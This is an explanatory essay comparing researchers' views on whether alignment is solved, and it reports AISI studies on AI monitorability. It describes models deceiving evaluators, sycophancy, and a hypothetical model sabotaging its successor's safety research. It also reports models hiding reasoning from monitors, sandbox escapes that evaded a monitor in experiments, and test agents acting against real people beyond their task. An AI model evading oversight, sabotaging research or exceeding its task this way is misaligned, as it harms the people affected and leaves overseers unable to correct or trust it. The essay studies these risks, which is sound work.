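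Leike's optimism also has a limit. He describes current alignment work as being "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what today's models produce. Once models do things their developers can't follow, improving them would be like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust". To help solve this problem, he wants people to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do the rest. Such a model would work at a level that human researchers could still check.

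Leike, Schulman and Wu had expressed similar reservations in 2022. They didn't expect RLHF to be enough to align artificial general intelligence, because it relies on people judging a model's work accurately. A model might learn to tell its evaluators what they want to hear, and GPT-4o later did something similar with its users.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, sees it as a useful first step. He has argued that researchers can work on harder alignment problems more productively once they have fixed the basic ones, and can learn more from a working system than from speculation about it. But he doesn't count every improvement to RLHF as progress in alignment. He expected the simple version to have trouble where people can't evaluate the consequences of an action, or where a model behaves well until it can do damage too quickly for anyone to stop it.

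Christiano also thinks people overestimate how much RLHF changes a model's behavior compared with other training methods. He thinks training ChatGPT only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. If he is right, the gains in safety may come less from reinforcement learning than from deciding what good answers look like and training the model to give them. That fits the experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, who used only examples.

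### Faults that allow no second attempt

Yudkowsky accepts that people can solve very difficult problems if they can keep trying. But he argues that an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone has to be safe the first time it operates at that level, because nobody would be left to correct a mistake. Developers can train only on failures they survive, so they would have to hope that what a weaker system learned still holds in a much more capable one, which might have learned to deceive them by looking safe. On this view, a long record of correcting chatbot errors is weak evidence that developers could avoid a fatal one.

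In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano agrees that developers must get the first critical attempt right, but argues that they can learn something about it from earlier experiments and failures. For example, researchers can study deception in weaker models before it becomes catastrophic. He also expects companies to keep training their models as they gradually improve, so safety training wouldn't have to remain effective through one enormous leap in intelligence.

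Christiano doesn't conclude that trial and error will be enough. People usually solve technical problems because failures force them to, but a company could build valuable AI products without solving alignment. Customers would notice a chatbot that insulted them and might leave, but a model that obeyed only until it had a chance to disobey could sell very well. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions, though not so much harder scientifically.

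Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, makes the opposing case in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He considers most current models well aligned and doesn't expect companies to fail at training away behavior they can easily detect. If that were the whole problem, alignment would be about as difficult as building a steam engine. He thinks it could still be as difficult as the Apollo program, and that little evidence so far rules this out.

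His reason is that the faults found so far have been easy to detect and address. The models wrote down their bad reasoning, misbehaved openly and took invented scenarios to be real, so researchers could see the problem, change the training and check whether the change had worked. More capable models may be better at hiding bad intentions, and people may not understand the models' work well enough to spot a problem.

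In early 2024 Hubinger had listed three ways that training might make a model misaligned, with his estimate of the chance that each would prove catastrophic:

- Training on text alone could produce a model with harmful aims, which he put at 5–10%. By late 2025 he had lowered this to 1–5%, because larger models had not developed that problem.
- Reinforcement learning could bring out a harmful character that the model had picked up from its original training data (10–15%). Companies had seen this happen, but only in forms that were easy to recognize.
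- Training a model to achieve long-term goals in the world, such as running a profitable business, could reward it for gaining resources and power (20–25%). He considered this the most worrying possibility and said that companies had barely begun such training.

The success of safety fine-tuning is weak evidence about the last of these, because chatbot companies were mostly training models to give good answers, not to pursue a goal for months. His lower estimate for the first shows that he takes experience into account where it is relevant to the danger.

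In the comments on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, one reader replied that developers can fail many times and still be fine, and that AI companies can learn from Grok's praise of Hitler as engineers learn from a collapsed bridge. The reader thought that no single new model would be so far ahead of the others that it could take over the world, and that each trustworthy model could help supervise the slightly smarter one that followed.

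Hubinger agreed that a sudden takeover by one new model was unlikely, but he was more worried about sabotage. A misaligned model that helps design its successor could pass on its own aims instead of its developers', perhaps by altering a few experimental results. The company would think its safety research was going well, and without a visible failure, it would have nothing to learn from until later models had much more power.

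He also argued that, because AI progress is exponential, each new model would be further ahead of its supervisor than the last one was. Another commenter objected that this depends on the unit of measurement. If the length of task a model can complete goes from one hour to two, four and eight, the gaps between models grow when counted in hours but stay the same when counted in doublings. Scores that combine many benchmarks had been rising in roughly a straight line. The argument depends on how hard it is for one model to supervise the next, which neither task length nor benchmark scores measure directly.

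*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) takes a position between these two, arguing that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. For example, if each new model failed half as often as the last but each failure did four times as much damage, the expected damage would double with each model. A company could then report steady progress on every safety test while the danger grew.

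Others think the outcome depends heavily on effort. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* cites the researcher Greenblatt's estimate that existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with international coordination and much more spending on safety. Someone with this view can credit routine fine-tuning with real achievements and still think the present effort is far too small.

### Whether people will still see the faults

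Leike and Hubinger agree that today's methods depend on people being able to see what models are doing. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how that ability might decline. By December the institute had measurements, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

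AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains why this matters for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Companies commonly have a second model review an agent's actions and written reasoning, so that the reviewer can stop the agent before it does damage. The reviewer has less to check if the agent no longer needs to write down its reasoning.

凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives some of the study's results. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the study could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at following instructions to keep a particular subject out of their written reasoning, but they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

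In another experiment, researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do. The monitor could see the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models.

That figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The researchers were testing a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions. The study shows what models can do when told to, but it gives no figure for how often they hide their reasoning in ordinary use.

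These results support Hubinger's warning more than Leike's optimism, because models wrote down their bad reasoning, which helped make earlier faults easy to find. The results have less bearing on the harms that chatbot companies have already reduced, since an abusive reply or instructions for a weapon are visible on the screen, whatever reasoning came before them. Concealment matters much more when an agent takes thousands of actions that nobody reads.

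Companies may also have less opportunity to learn from public use of their products. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned in October that risks were appearing earlier, while companies were still developing their models. The institute had just had such a problem itself, which it describes in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In a test of hacking ability, it had given AI agents internet access, as a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people that was not part of their task.

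AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered their design. By October 1 it could resume most of its work. The institute had found a new kind of fault and corrected its procedures within weeks, much as Leike would hope. But it learned of the fault only after the agents had acted against people outside the test, and it might not have had time to correct a worse one.

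To study hidden faults without waiting for a disaster, Hubinger proposes that researchers deliberately train a model to have a particular fault, then test whether their usual methods can find and remove it. Because they know what the fault is, they can tell whether the methods removed it or only taught the model to hide it. He particularly wants such experiments on models trained to pursue long-term goals, for which experience with chatbots provides the least guidance.
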